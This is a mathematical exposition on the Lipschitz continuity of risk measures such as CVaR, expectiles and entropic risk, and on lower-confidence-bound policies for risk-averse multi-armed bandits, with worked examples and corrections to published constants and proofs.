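For losses between $a$ and $b$, the area between two graphs is at most $b-a$ times the largest gap. Every measure with constant $L$ under $W_1$ therefore has constant at most $(b-a)L$ under the supremum distance, which for CVaR is $(b-a)/(1-\alpha)$. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, prove the CVaR bound directly for losses in $[0,D]$ by writing CVaR as a distortion measure,

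$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\int_0^D\min\Big\{\frac{1-F(x)}{1-\alpha},\,1\Big\}\,dx .$$

Changing $F(x)$ by at most $\eta$ changes the integrand by at most $\eta/(1-\alpha)$. The interval has length $D$, so the integral changes by at most $D\eta/(1-\alpha)$. This bound is also exact in the example, since 29 × 20 × 0.05 = 29.

### Constants for other measures

For a spectral measure, the Lipschitz constant follows from the horizontal form of $W_1$. The risks of $F$ and $G$ differ by $\int_0^1\phi(u)\,(F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u))\,du$, which is at most the largest value of $\phi$ times $W_1(F,G)$. For a distortion measure, the steepest slope of the distortion function $w$ serves as the constant. No smaller constant works, because a loss of 1 with probability $p$, and otherwise 0, has risk $w(p)$, and two such losses with probabilities $p$ and $q$ are $|p-q|$ apart in $W_1$.

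For utility-based shortfall, the slope of $l$ must be bounded above and below. Suppose $l$ rises by at least $k>0$ and at most $K$ per unit of loss. Let $m$ be the risk of $X$, so that $\mathbb{E}[l(X-m)]\le0$. Replacing $X$ by $Y$ raises this expectation by at most $K\,W_1(F,G)$. Subtracting a further $c$ from the loss lowers the expectation by at least $kc$, so $c=(K/k)\,W_1(F,G)$ is enough to make $Y$ acceptable. The Lipschitz constant is therefore $K/k$, as Tan and colleagues state.

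Prashanth and Bhat give the Lipschitz constant as $K$ alone, which cannot be right. If $l(x)=x/2$, then $K=1/2$, but the shortfall measure is the mean, whose constant is 1. In their proof, they introduce a multiplier for the constraint and treat a certain function as having slope at most 1, but its slope grows with the multiplier, which is unbounded.

The corrected constant agrees with an independent result for expectiles, the shortfall measures whose $l$ has slope $c_1$ above zero and slope $c_2\le c_1$ below zero. *A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles* (2013) gives their constant under $W_1$ as $c_1/c_2$. It also gives a smaller constant, $(c_1/c_2-1)/2$, for distributions with the same mean. When $c_1=4c_2$, this reduces the constant from 4 to 1.5.

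Entropic risk uses $l(t)=e^t-1$, whose slope has no upper limit and comes arbitrarily close to zero. It is Lipschitz only if losses have known bounds $a$ and $b$. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2023) gives the constant as $e^{\theta(b-a)}$ under $W_1$. For illnesses of up to 30 days, $\theta=0.1$ per day gives a constant of about 20, the same as for CVaR at level 0.95. With $\theta=1$, the assumption still holds, but the constant is about $10^{13}$, which makes the error margin too wide to be useful to a policy.

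Wan and colleagues show that the variance of losses in $[0,D]$ has a constant of at most $3D^2$ under the supremum distance. They bound the change in the average squared loss and the change in the squared mean separately. Combining the two into a single integral improves this to $D^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)-\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\int_0^D\big(2x-\mathbb{E}X-\mathbb{E}Y\big)\big(G(x)-F(x)\big)\,dx .$$

The first factor has absolute value at most $2D$, and the integral of that absolute value is at most $D^2$.

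| Measure | Coherent | Constant under $W_1$ | Constant under supremum distance, losses in $[a,b]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | $1$ | $b-a$ |
| CVaR | yes | $1/(1-\alpha)$ | $(b-a)/(1-\alpha)$ |
| Spectral | yes | $\sup\phi$ | $(b-a)\sup\phi$ |
| Distortion, concave $w$ with finite slope | yes | $\sup w'$ | $(b-a)\sup w'$ |
| Expectile, $c_1\ge c_2$ | yes | $c_1/c_2$ | $(b-a)\,c_1/c_2$ |
| Shortfall, slopes from $k$ to $K$ | only if an expectile | $K/k$ | $(b-a)K/k$ |
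| Entropic, losses in $[a,b]$ | no | $e^{\theta(b-a)}$ | $(e^{\theta(b-a)}-1)/\theta$ |
| Mean plus $\lambda$ × variance, losses in $[a,b]$ | no | $1+2\lambda(b-a)$ | $(b-a)+\lambda(b-a)^2$ |
| Distortion, $w(p)=\sqrt p$ | yes | none | none |
| Largest possible loss | yes | none | none |
| Value-at-risk | no | none | none |

These constants are worst cases over all allowed distributions. Liang and Luo also compute smaller local constants for distributions near the observed one.

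### Coherence is a separate property

A shortfall measure can be Lipschitz without being coherent. Let $l(x)=x$ for $x\le1$ and $l(x)=2x-1$ for $x>1$. The Lipschitz constant is 2. A coin toss between losses of 0 and 2 has risk 1, because subtracting 1 leaves −1 and 1, where $l$ averages zero. Coherence requires positive homogeneity, so tripling the losses should triple the risk to 3. But subtracting 3 leaves −3 and 3, where $l$ takes the values −3 and 5. Their average is positive, so the risk is higher than 3, at 3⅔. Homogeneity fails because the slope of $l$ changes at a fixed loss of 1, which makes the measure depend on the unit of loss.

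Some risk measures that violate monotonicity are still Lipschitz, such as the mean plus the mean absolute deviation. Moving from $F$ to $G$ changes the mean by at most $W_1(F,G)$ and the mean absolute deviation by at most twice that, so the Lipschitz constant of the sum is at most 3.

Conversely, the distortion measure with $w(p)=\sqrt p$ is coherent but not Lipschitz. To show this, Tan and colleagues compare two arms that give a loss of 1 with probabilities $4\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and 0 otherwise. Their risks are $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which differ by $\sqrt\varepsilon$, while their distributions differ by $3\varepsilon$ under both distances. (Tan and colleagues print $\varepsilon$ instead of $3\varepsilon$, which does not affect the argument.) The ratio of the two differences, $1/(3\sqrt\varepsilon)$, is about 3 when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and about 33 when $\varepsilon=0.0001$,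 and it grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.

A different norm would not help. The difference between the two distribution functions is always $3\varepsilon$ times the same fixed function, so any norm of it shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which is faster than $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The standard deviation violates the Lipschitz assumption in the same way near a deterministic loss, since a loss that is 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise has standard deviation $\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$.

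The largest possible loss, or essential supremum, fails more severely. It is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero, and the limit of CVaR as $\alpha$ tends to 1. It satisfies all four axioms, but an arm that gives a loss of 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ has risk 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$ and risk 0 when $\varepsilon=0$, so the measure is not even continuous. No number of harmless outcomes observed from an arm can rule out a rarer bad outcome that would raise the risk to 1. CVaR approaches this failure as $\alpha$ increases, with its constant rising from 20 at level 0.95 to 1,000 at level 0.999.

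To satisfy the Lipschitz assumption, a coherent measure needs a limit on how strongly it can reweight probabilities. Ruszczyński and Shapiro showed that a coherent measure is a worst-case expectation over a set of reweighted distributions. If no reweighting in the set multiplies a probability by more than $C$, then the risks of $X$ and $Y$ differ by at most $C\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|$. If the measure is also law-invariant, one can choose the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ that minimises $\mathbb{E}|X-Y|$, and the bound becomes $C\,W_1(F,G)$. CVaR has $C=1/(1-\alpha)$. The square-root distortion has no finite $C$, because it multiplies the probability of the worst fraction $v$ of outcomes by $1/\sqrt v$, which grows without limit as $v$ shrinks.

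### What the assumption excludes

The excluded measures are therefore those that jump, like value-at-risk, and those that give unlimited weight to very rare events. The latter include a well-known description of human attitudes to risk. In cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman model how people exaggerate small probabilities. Their weight function for losses, as Prashanth and Bhat quote it, is

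$$w(p)=\frac{p^{0.69}}{\big(p^{0.69}+(1-p)^{0.69}\big)^{1/0.69}} .$$

The probability weighting function treats a probability of 1 per cent as 4 per cent, and a probability of one in 10,000 as about 17 in 10,000. The ratio of weighted to actual probability grows without limit as the probability $p$ approaches zero, so the function's slope at zero is infinite. Prashanth and Bhat put risk measures that use such functions in a separate class with a weaker continuity condition, and *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (2025) uses Hölder continuity, which allows the risk to change with a fractional power of the distance between distributions.

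A decision maker can approximate the measure with little loss, for example by replacing $\sqrt p$ with $10p$ for $p<0.01$. The new function is still concave, so the measure remains coherent, and its steepest slope is 10. For losses in $[0,1]$, the value of the measure changes by at most 0.025. The approximation gives up the extra sensitivity to events rarer than one in a hundred, but a policy with a few hundred observations could hardly estimate the probabilities of such events anyway.

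The exclusion also depends on which distributions the learner has to compare. If an arm's mean is unknown but its noise distribution is fixed, changing the mean only shifts the losses. *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (2026) proves that a distorted value then changes by at most twice the shift, even if the weight function is discontinuous. The examples above all rely on changing the probability of a rare outcome, and a shift cannot change that probability.

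### How the choice of distance matters

Without known bounds on the losses, even the mean is not Lipschitz under the supremum distance. For example, a loss that equals $1/\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise is at distance $\varepsilon$ from a loss that is always 0, but their means differ by 1. Under $W_1$, the mean and CVaR remain Lipschitz with the same constants for every distribution with a finite mean. Wan and colleagues use the supremum distance and name this as a limitation of their approach.

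With bounded losses the supremum distance has the advantage, because its error bounds are much sharper. Liang and Luo quote a bound for each distance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the empirical distribution of $s$ losses in $[a,b]$ satisfies

$$\|\hat F-F\|_\infty\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2s}},$$

and, for $s\ge\ln(1/\delta)$,

$$W_1(\hat F,F)\le\frac{256(b-a)}{\sqrt s}+8(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{e\ln(1/\delta)}{s}} .$$

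For 100 losses in $[0,1]$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the supremum distance is 0.136 and the bound on $W_1$ is 27.9. Two distributions on $[0,1]$ are never more than 1 apart in $W_1$, so the second bound is vacuous until the policy has observed about 78,000 losses. On $[0,1]$, $W_1$ is at most the supremum distance, so the same 100 losses already give $W_1(\hat F,F)\le0.136$. The constants in the $W_1$ bound are large because its proof also covers unbounded, sub-Gaussian losses, for which $W_1$ is worth using.

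More risk measures are Lipschitz under stronger distances. The distance $W_p$ is the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of how far losses have to move, so it penalises long moves more heavily. *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that a risk measure is Lipschitz under $W_p$ if the $q$-th moment of its reweighting factors is bounded, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The factors for the square-root distortion have no upper bound, but they have finite moments of every order below 2. With $p=3$ and $q=3/2$, the measure is Lipschitz with a constant of about 1.26.

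$W_\infty$, the largest of the Wasserstein distances, is the farthest that any loss has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that every monotone, translation-equivariant risk measure on bounded losses is Lipschitz with respect to $W_\infty$. For a law-invariant measure, this follows because if $X\le Y+c$ always, then monotonicity and translation equivariance give $\rho(X)\le\rho(Y)+c$. Value-at-risk and the largest possible loss are both Lipschitz in this sense.

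Choosing a stronger distance to satisfy the Lipschitz assumption does not help the learner, because the empirical distribution must also be close to the true one in that distance. If an arm gives a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the observed frequency of losses is 0.101, the distance is 0.001 under $W_1$, 0.1 under $W_3$ and 1 under $W_\infty$. The distance therefore has to control the risk while still letting the empirical distribution converge quickly.

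### The stability condition

The idea of combining these two requirements in a general bandit theory goes back to Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018), in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*. They wanted to replace the separate analysis of each risk criterion with conditions that one could check. In the journal version, *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives*, they call a criterion stable under a chosen norm if there are constants $c,\upsilon>0$ and $q\ge1$ such that

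$$|\rho(F)-\rho(G)|\le c\big(\|F-G\|+\|F-G\|^q\big)$$

for every mixture $F$ of the arms' distributions and every $G$, and

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\|\hat F_{i,s}-F_i\|\ge x\big)\le2e^{-\upsilon s x^2}$$

for every arm $i$, sample size $s$ and $x>0$. The extra power lets the risk grow faster than linearly when distributions are far apart. Between mixtures of the arms, whose distances never exceed some diameter $D$, the condition reduces to an ordinary Lipschitz bound with constant $c(1+D^{q-1})$.

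One may choose the norm to suit the criterion, and it may be a seminorm, under which different distributions can be at distance zero. For the mean, Cassel and colleagues use the absolute difference between means. The second requirement is then Hoeffding's inequality, and the theory recovers the standard bound for average rewards without estimating the whole distribution. They treat entropic risk and mean-variance similarly, since each is a function of one or two expectations.

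CVaR does not reduce to a fixed list of expectations, so the paper uses a norm based on the supremum distance. For tail fraction $\tau$, this gives the parameter $c=4/(\tau\min\{\tau,1-\tau\})$, which is 1,600 at $\tau=0.05$. Bounding CVaR directly for losses in $[0,1]$ gives a constant of 20. The policy's error margin is proportional to $c$, so the general theory is a poor guide to how much exploration CVaR needs.

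Because the condition refers to particular arms, it can admit criteria that are not Lipschitz over all distributions. For example, if an arm's losses have density at least $f_0$ around the relevant quantile, a small change of $\eta$ in the distribution function moves the value-at-risk by at most $\eta/f_0$. But the condition also covers mixtures of arms. Suppose one arm's losses are uniform on $[0,1]$, another's are uniform on $[2,3]$, and $\alpha=0.5$. Each arm has density 1 around its median, but the distribution function of an even mixture is flat at 0.5 between 1 and 2, so an arbitrarily small change can move the value-at-risk from 1 to 2. Cassel and colleagues need mixtures because they evaluate the whole sequence of outcomes, which draws on several arms.

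The second requirement also makes the definition assume light tails. Prashanth and Bhat point out that it fails under the usual norms when tails are heavier than sub-Gaussian. They therefore treat the continuity of the risk measure separately from the convergence of the empirical distribution. The constant $1/(1-\alpha)$ for CVaR then applies to both light and heavy tails, and only the bound on $W_1(\hat F,F)$ changes.

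## The lower-confidence-bound rule

A policy that always pulls the arm with the lowest estimated risk can settle on a bad arm after a few misleading losses, as the greedy rule for means can. The lower-confidence-bound rule adjusts each arm's estimate for its uncertainty.

### From data to an index

Suppose losses lie in $[0,1]$ and an arm has given $m$ of them. The policy starts by computing $\rho(\hat F_m)$, the risk of the arm's empirical distribution. For bounded losses, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far $\hat F_m$ is likely to be from the true distribution $F$:

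$$\mathbb{P}\big(\|\hat F_m-F\|_\infty>\eta\big)\le 2e^{-2m\eta^2}.$$

The DKW inequality holds for every distribution and every sample size. At a single threshold $x$, $\hat F_m(x)$ is an average of $m$ independent zeros and ones, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same right-hand side. The DKW inequality gives this bound for all thresholds simultaneously. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved it in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front, and Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2.

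Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the bound that Liang and Luo quote, $\eta=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated risk is then within $L\eta$ of the true risk, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant under the supremum distance. The policy subtracts this margin. After pulling each arm once, it always pulls the arm with the smallest value of

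$$\rho(\hat F_{i,m})-L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},\qquad m=T_i(t-1).$$

For CVaR, $L=1/(1-\alpha)$. Tan and colleagues also use the DKW inequality to give a tail bound for distorted risks of bounded losses, which leads to the same margin.

For example, take CVaR at $\alpha=0.8$, so that $L=5$, and suppose the policy has pulled arm 1 400 times and arm 2 100 times. Every loss was 0 or 1. Arm 1 gave 40 losses of 1, and arm 2 gave 12. The worst fifth of arm 1's losses consists of 80 observations, half of them equal to 1, so its estimated CVaR is 0.5. For arm 2, 12 of the worst 20 losses equal 1, so the estimate is 0.6. With $\delta=0.05$ the margins are

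$$5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{800}}\approx0.34\qquad\text{and}\qquad5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{200}}\approx0.68,$$

and the indices are 0.16 and −0.08. The policy pulls arm 2, although arm 2 has the higher estimated risk. (The true CVaR cannot be negative here. A negative index only means that the bound does not exclude a CVaR of 0.) If 12 per cent of arm 2's later losses are also 1, its index catches up with arm 1's after about 140 more pulls, and the policy goes back to arm 1. If the early losses were bad luck and the true share is 4 per cent, the estimate falls towards 0.2 and the policy learns that arm 2 is safer.

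A fixed $\delta$ simplifies calculation by hand, but over a long horizon $\delta$ has to shrink, as in UCB1, so that neglected arms are pulled again. The number of pulls $m$ also depends on the losses, since an arm that starts badly gets fewer pulls, whereas the DKW inequality applies to a sample size fixed in advance. The usual remedy is to require the bound to hold for every possible $m$ up to $t$, which multiplies the failure probability by at most $t$. With $\delta=t^{-4}$, the failure probability for each arm in round $t$ is then at most $t^{-3}$, and these bounds sum to about 1.2 over all rounds.

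### Risk-LCB

When losses have no known bounds, the policy needs a bound on the Wasserstein distance $W_1(\hat F_m,F)$ instead. Prashanth and Bhat take one from the work of Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin. For sub-Gaussian losses it has the form

$$\mathbb{P}\big(W_1(\hat F_m,F)>\varepsilon\big)\le Ce^{-cm\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ and $c$ depend only on the sub-Gaussian parameter. They use it in a policy called Risk-LCB, whose margin after $m$ pulls is

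$$\frac{2}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(Ct)}{cm}} .$$

Prashanth and Bhat present the policy for general risk measures but write it with the CVaR constant, $1/(1-\alpha)$. For another Lipschitz measure, $L$ should replace this constant. The paper gives no values for $C$ and $c$, so the policy cannot be run as written.

Tan and colleagues supply explicit numbers. Their version of Risk-LCB pulls the arm with the smallest value of

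$$\rho(\hat F_{i,m})-\frac{L\sigma\big(32\sqrt{e\ln t}+512\big)}{\sqrt m},$$

where $L$ is now the constant under $W_1$. The 512 allows for the distance between $\hat F_m$ and $F$ in a typical sample, and the term with $\ln t$ allows for unlucky samples. Both are very generous. For losses in $[0,1]$, the expected distance is at most $1/(2\sqrt m)$, because the expected gap between the two distribution functions is at most $1/(2\sqrt m)$ at each threshold. With $\sigma=1/2$, the allowance is $256/\sqrt m$, which is 512 times as large.

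The published justification also has a gap. The concentration bound behind this margin applies only when the failure probability $\delta$ is at least $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the arm's number of pulls. Tan and colleagues set $\delta=8/t^4$ and state that this meets the constraint. This value exceeds $e^{-t}$ for every $t$, but an arm has usually had far fewer than $t$ pulls, so $\delta$ can fall below $e^{-m}$. In round 501, the bound applies only to arms with at least 23 pulls.

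The margin is wide enough that this does not break the rule. $W_1(\hat F_m,F)$ is at most the average distance of the observed losses from the mean $\mu$, plus $\mathbb{E}|X-\mu|$, which is at most $\sigma$. If an arm has fewer than $4\ln t$ pulls and its error exceeds the margin, the root-mean-square distance of its observed losses from $\mu$ must be more than $25\sigma$. A direct calculation with sub-Gaussian tails shows that the probability of this is below $t^{-600}$. So the regret theorem for Risk-LCB, which gives logarithmic growth in the horizon, does not fail at this step.

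### RA-LCB

Xu and colleagues leave the form of the margin open and state a condition that it must satisfy. Their policy, RA-LCB (Risk-Averse Lower Confidence Bound), pulls the arm with the smallest index

$$B_{i,t}=\rho(\hat F_{i,m})-\varepsilon_\rho(t,m,K,\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is a constant chosen by the user. The condition is that, for some constant $C$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\rho(\hat F_{i,m})-\rho(F_i)|\ge\varepsilon_\rho(t,m,K,\delta)\big)\le\frac{C\delta}{t^2K}.$$

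Each of the $K$ arms has at most $t$ possible sample sizes, so the probability that any of these bounds fails in round $t$ is at most $C\delta/t$. Over $n$ rounds, the expected number of rounds with a failure grows at most like $C\delta\ln n$.

For CVaR with losses in $[0,M]$, Xu and colleagues use the margin

$$\left[\frac{M}{1-\alpha}\Big(1-\frac{3\delta}{t}\Big)+2\Big(1+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big)m(\alpha)\right]\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2t^2K/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

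The two terms in the brackets cover the error in the average excess over the quantile and the error in the quantile itself. Here $m(\alpha)$, which is unrelated to the number of pulls $m$, is an upper bound on $1/f_i$ at the quantile, where $f_i$ is the arm's density. The user has to know this bound in advance, and it does not exist for arms with discrete losses, such as those in the example. Xu and colleagues derive the quantile term from an expansion whose remainder vanishes as the sample grows, but they treat the remainder as negligible at every sample size, so their derivation does not establish the condition for small samples.

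The DKW inequality removes both problems. Replacing the bracket by $M/(1-\alpha)$ gives a margin that fails with probability at most $\delta/(t^2K)$, so the margin satisfies the condition with $C=1$ for every distribution on $[0,M]$. For losses uniform on $[0,1]$ and $\alpha=0.8$, this lowers the factor in front of the square root from about 17 to 5.

Mean-deviation risk is the mean plus $\gamma$ times a deviation of order $p$. Xu and colleagues describe their margin for it as the sum of a bound for the mean and a bound for the deviation, but they print a minus sign between the two. With $p=1$ the printed margin is always negative, and subtracting it raises the index of a rarely pulled arm, so the policy would avoid the arms it has sampled least. The sign should be plus, and the second bound should be multiplied by $\gamma$. Even with these corrections, the margin for $p=2$ shrinks only like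 $m^{-1/4}$, because the standard deviation is not Lipschitz near a constant loss.

The table compares the margins for CVaR at $\alpha=0.8$ in round 501 for arms with 400 and 100 pulls. The RA-LCB row assumes uniform losses, two arms and $\delta=0.05$.

| Margin | 400 pulls | 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| DKW, $\delta=0.05$ | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| DKW, $\delta=t^{-4}$ | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| RA-LCB | 2.5 | 4.9 |
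| Risk-LCB (Tan and colleagues), $\sigma=1/2$ | 80 | 161 |

Since these losses cannot exceed 1, a margin above 1 gives no information about an arm's risk. It still affects which arm the policy chooses, because a wider margin makes an arm more likely to be chosen. With the Risk-LCB margin, each arm needs about three million pulls before the margin falls below 1, and for most of that time the policy divides its pulls almost equally between the arms. The theorem is valid, but the DKW margin is the better choice for bounded losses. Minimising the risk over all distributions close to the observed one can tighten the index further.

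### Optimism and pessimism

A risk-averse policy can be optimistic, minimising a lower bound on risk, because $\rho$ and the margin deal with different kinds of uncertainty. Losses would remain random even if every distribution were known exactly, and $\rho$ expresses how much the decision maker dislikes that randomness. The margin measures uncertainty about the distributions themselves, which more pulls reduce. Two policies can therefore agree on the best arm and still treat unfamiliar arms in opposite ways. In the example, a pessimistic policy would compare the upper bounds, 0.84 for arm 1 and 1.28 for arm 2, and pull arm 1.

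Greater risk aversion even widens the margin. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 0.95 increases $L$ from 5 to 20, so the policy keeps trying an uncertain arm for longer because it has to learn about rarer losses. This experimentation also adds variability to the overall sequence of losses, which Sani and colleagues call exploration risk. That is a further drawback for someone who dislikes such variability.

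Optimism works for an online learner because its mistakes generate the data that correct them. Let $\hat\rho_i$ be the estimated risk of arm $i$, $\rho_i$ its true risk and $w_i$ its margin, and suppose that every estimate is within its margin of the truth. Write $\rho_*$, $\hat\rho_*$ and $w_*$ for the same quantities for the best arm. If an optimistic policy pulls arm $j$, then $\hat\rho_j-w_j\le\hat\rho_*-w_*\le\rho_*$, and hence

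$$\rho_j\le\hat\rho_j+w_j\le\rho_*+2w_j .$$

If a pessimistic policy pulls arm $k$, then $\hat\rho_k+w_k\le\hat\rho_*+w_*$, and hence

$$\rho_k\le\hat\rho_k+w_k\le\hat\rho_*+w_*\le\rho_*+2w_* .$$

An optimistic policy's excess risk is at most twice the margin of the arm it pulls, and pulling the arm shrinks that margin. A pessimistic policy's excess risk is at most twice the margin of the best arm, which does not shrink while the policy pulls other arms.

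The literature sometimes confuses pessimistic and optimistic rules. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* groups MARAB, the pessimistic algorithm of Galichet and colleagues, with optimistic rules that add a confidence bound to an estimated CVaR of rewards. MARAB's formula in the original paper subtracts the bound. Galichet and colleagues write that MV-LCB, the mean-variance policy of Sani and colleagues, maximises its lower bound. MV-LCB minimises that bound, as *Risk-Averse Explore-Then-Commit Algorithms for Finite-Time Bandits* (2019) correctly states.

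### MARAB and the danger of never returning

In terms of losses and the tail fraction $\tau$, MARAB pulls the arm with the smallest value of

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_i+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln\lceil\tau t\rceil}{\lceil\tau m\rceil}},$$

where the estimate is the average of the arm's $\lceil\tau m\rceil$ largest losses and $C>0$ is a constant set by the user.

Despite its caution, MARAB explores a little at the start. Until an arm has had more than $1/\tau$ pulls, its estimate is its largest loss so far, which can never fall. Repeated pulls therefore tend to make an arm look worse, and the policy switches to another. The margin doesn't affect the choice of arm during this phase, because $\lceil\tau m\rceil=1$ for every arm.

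The same mechanism explains why the limiting algorithm, MIN, which ranks arms by their worst observed outcome, needs no exploration term. The largest observed loss never exceeds the largest possible one, so the estimate is already an optimistic bound. Galichet and colleagues show that the estimate also converges quickly if an arm's losses have density at least $A$ near their upper limit. The probability that all $m$ losses fall short of the limit by more than $\varepsilon$ is then at most $(1-A\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-Am\varepsilon}$. For CVaR, however, the largest observed loss can be a large overestimate, and MARAB has no term that corrects it.

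Suppose arm 1 always loses 0.5, and arm 2 loses 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise loses nothing. With $\tau=0.2$, their CVaRs are 0.5 and 0.25, so arm 2 is better. MARAB first pulls each arm once, and arm 2 loses 1 on that pull with probability 0.05. If it does, arm 1 has the lower estimated CVaR, 0.5 against 1, and its margin never exceeds arm 2's, so MARAB never pulls arm 2 again. Every later pull then adds 0.25 to the regret, so the expected regret is at least about $0.0125n$ for any $C$. A policy that subtracts the DKW margin with $\delta=t^{-4}$ returns to arm 2 on the fourth pull.

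Galichet and colleagues tested MARAB on 1,000 random problems with 20 arms each, over 2,000 and 4,000 pulls. Its regret for the mean was slightly higher than that of a tuned UCB policy, and the difference did not seem to grow with the horizon. MV-LCB had the highest regret. On two representative problems, MARAB's bad outcomes were milder than those of a policy that began by pulling all arms equally often.

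These results provide little evidence about pessimism, though. The tuned value of $C$ was 0.001, which keeps the margin below 0.003 for outcomes between 0 and 1, so MARAB in effect pulled the arm with the lowest estimated CVaR. Regret for the mean also does not show how often MARAB found the arm with the lowest true CVaR.

### Pessimism with logged data

The argument for optimism no longer holds when the learner cannot collect more data. Suppose a hospital has records for 51 treatments, with losses in $[0,1]$. One treatment has 10,000 records, and the others have four each. For CVaR at $\alpha=0.8$, margins that hold simultaneously for all 51 treatments with 95 per cent probability are about 0.10 for the well-documented treatment and 4.9 for the rest. Minimising the lower bound commits the hospital to one of the poorly documented treatments, whereas minimising the upper bound selects the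 well-documented one. If that treatment is the best or close to it, the choice is good however little the hospital knows about the other 50.

Wan and colleagues prove this property for Lipschitz risk measures in a more general setting, where the learner chooses a rule that assigns actions to people based on their characteristics. The data come from an earlier rule that chose actions at random with known probabilities. To estimate the loss distribution under a new rule, they take the cases where the earlier rule chose the same action as the new one would and weight each by the inverse of the probability that the earlier rule chose that action. Cases where the earlier rule could never have chosen the new rule's action contain no information about the new rule, so Wan and colleagues assign them the largest possible loss and add their share of the data to the error margin. Assigning them the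 smallest possible loss would bias the choice towards untested rules.

The selected rule's excess risk is then at most $2L$ times the error bound for the best rule's loss distribution, regardless of the errors for the other rules. Earlier methods that compared point estimates needed good data on every candidate. Here the old data need to cover only the best rule's actions, and the excess risk then shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ records, up to logarithmic factors.

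Wan and colleagues' guarantee has the same rate for risk-averse objectives as for the mean, and they conclude that risk aversion is statistically no harder than minimising the mean. However, the guarantee is also proportional to $L$, which for losses in $[0,1]$ is 1 for the mean and 20 for CVaR at level 0.95. CVaR therefore needs about 400 times as many records as the mean for the same guarantee.

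Their argument that no method can achieve a better rate also needs repair. They infer from monotonicity that the best rule's losses are no larger than any other rule's at every quantile. Monotonicity only guarantees that a rule whose losses are no larger at every quantile has no larger risk. For example, treatment A, with three days of illness for everyone, can have a lower CVaR at level 0.95 than treatment B, even though most patients recover sooner under B. A lower bound only needs some hard problems, however, so the argument can be restricted to losses of 0 or 1, where one of any two distributions is always at least as good as the other at every quantile.

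## Risk gaps and the proof of the finite-time regret bound

When the lower-confidence-bound rule pulls a bad arm, the observation narrows that arm's margin and makes the same mistake less likely. The proof of the regret bound counts how many such pulls can occur before the margin is too narrow to cause another, then multiplies that count by the arm's excess risk.

### Risk gap and per-pull regret

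Let $\rho_i=\rho(F_i)$ be the true risk of arm $i$ and $\rho_*=\min_i\rho_i$ the lowest risk of any arm. The risk gap of arm $i$ is $\Delta_i=\rho_i-\rho_*$. Per-pull regret adds up the gaps of the arms that the policy pulls:

$$R_n=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^n(\rho_{I_t}-\rho_*)\Big]=\sum_{i=1}^K\Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)].$$

The second equality groups the pulls by arm, as for the mean, and requires no property of the risk measure. If $\rho$ is the mean, $R_n$ is the classical regret. For other measures, $R_n$ depends on which arms the policy pulls and not on the losses that follow, so it is not the risk of the total loss. One reason to define regret this way is that a definition based on the observed losses could penalise a policy merely for switching between two equally good arms (Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee, 2014, *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*).

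Tan and colleagues define regret as $n\max_i\rho_i$ minus the summed risks of the arms pulled. The maximum is right for rewards, but their policy minimises risk. Under the formula as printed, a policy that always pulls the least risky arm has the highest possible regret, and their theorem would be false. The definition needs a minimum, as in Prashanth and Bhat and in Liang and Luo.

The gap depends on the risk measure as well as on the arms. Arm A from the earlier examples loses 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while arm B always loses 0.2. The CVaR of arm B is 0.2 at every level $\alpha$. The CVaR of arm A is $0.1/(1-\alpha)$ for $\alpha \le 0.9$ and 1 for higher levels. In the risk-neutral case, $\alpha=0$, A is better by 0.1. This gap shrinks as $\alpha$ rises, and the arms tie at $\alpha=0.5$. B is better at higher levels, and the gap grows to 0.3 at $\alpha=0.8$ and 0.8 at $\alpha=0.9$,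 after which it stays constant.

### Counting the pulls of a bad arm

Tan and colleagues state a regret theorem for their version of Risk-LCB, whose margin after $m$ pulls of an arm is

$$w=\frac{L\sigma b_t}{\sqrt m},\qquad b_t=32\sqrt{e\ln t}+512,$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant under the Wasserstein distance and $\sigma$ is the sub-Gaussian parameter. The theorem gives

$$R_n\le\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\Big(\frac{4L^2\sigma^2b_n^2}{\Delta_i}+28K\Delta_i\Big).$$

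The survey gives no proof. Prashanth and Bhat prove a version with unspecified constants by adapting Auer and colleagues' argument for UCB1, and the same steps work here.

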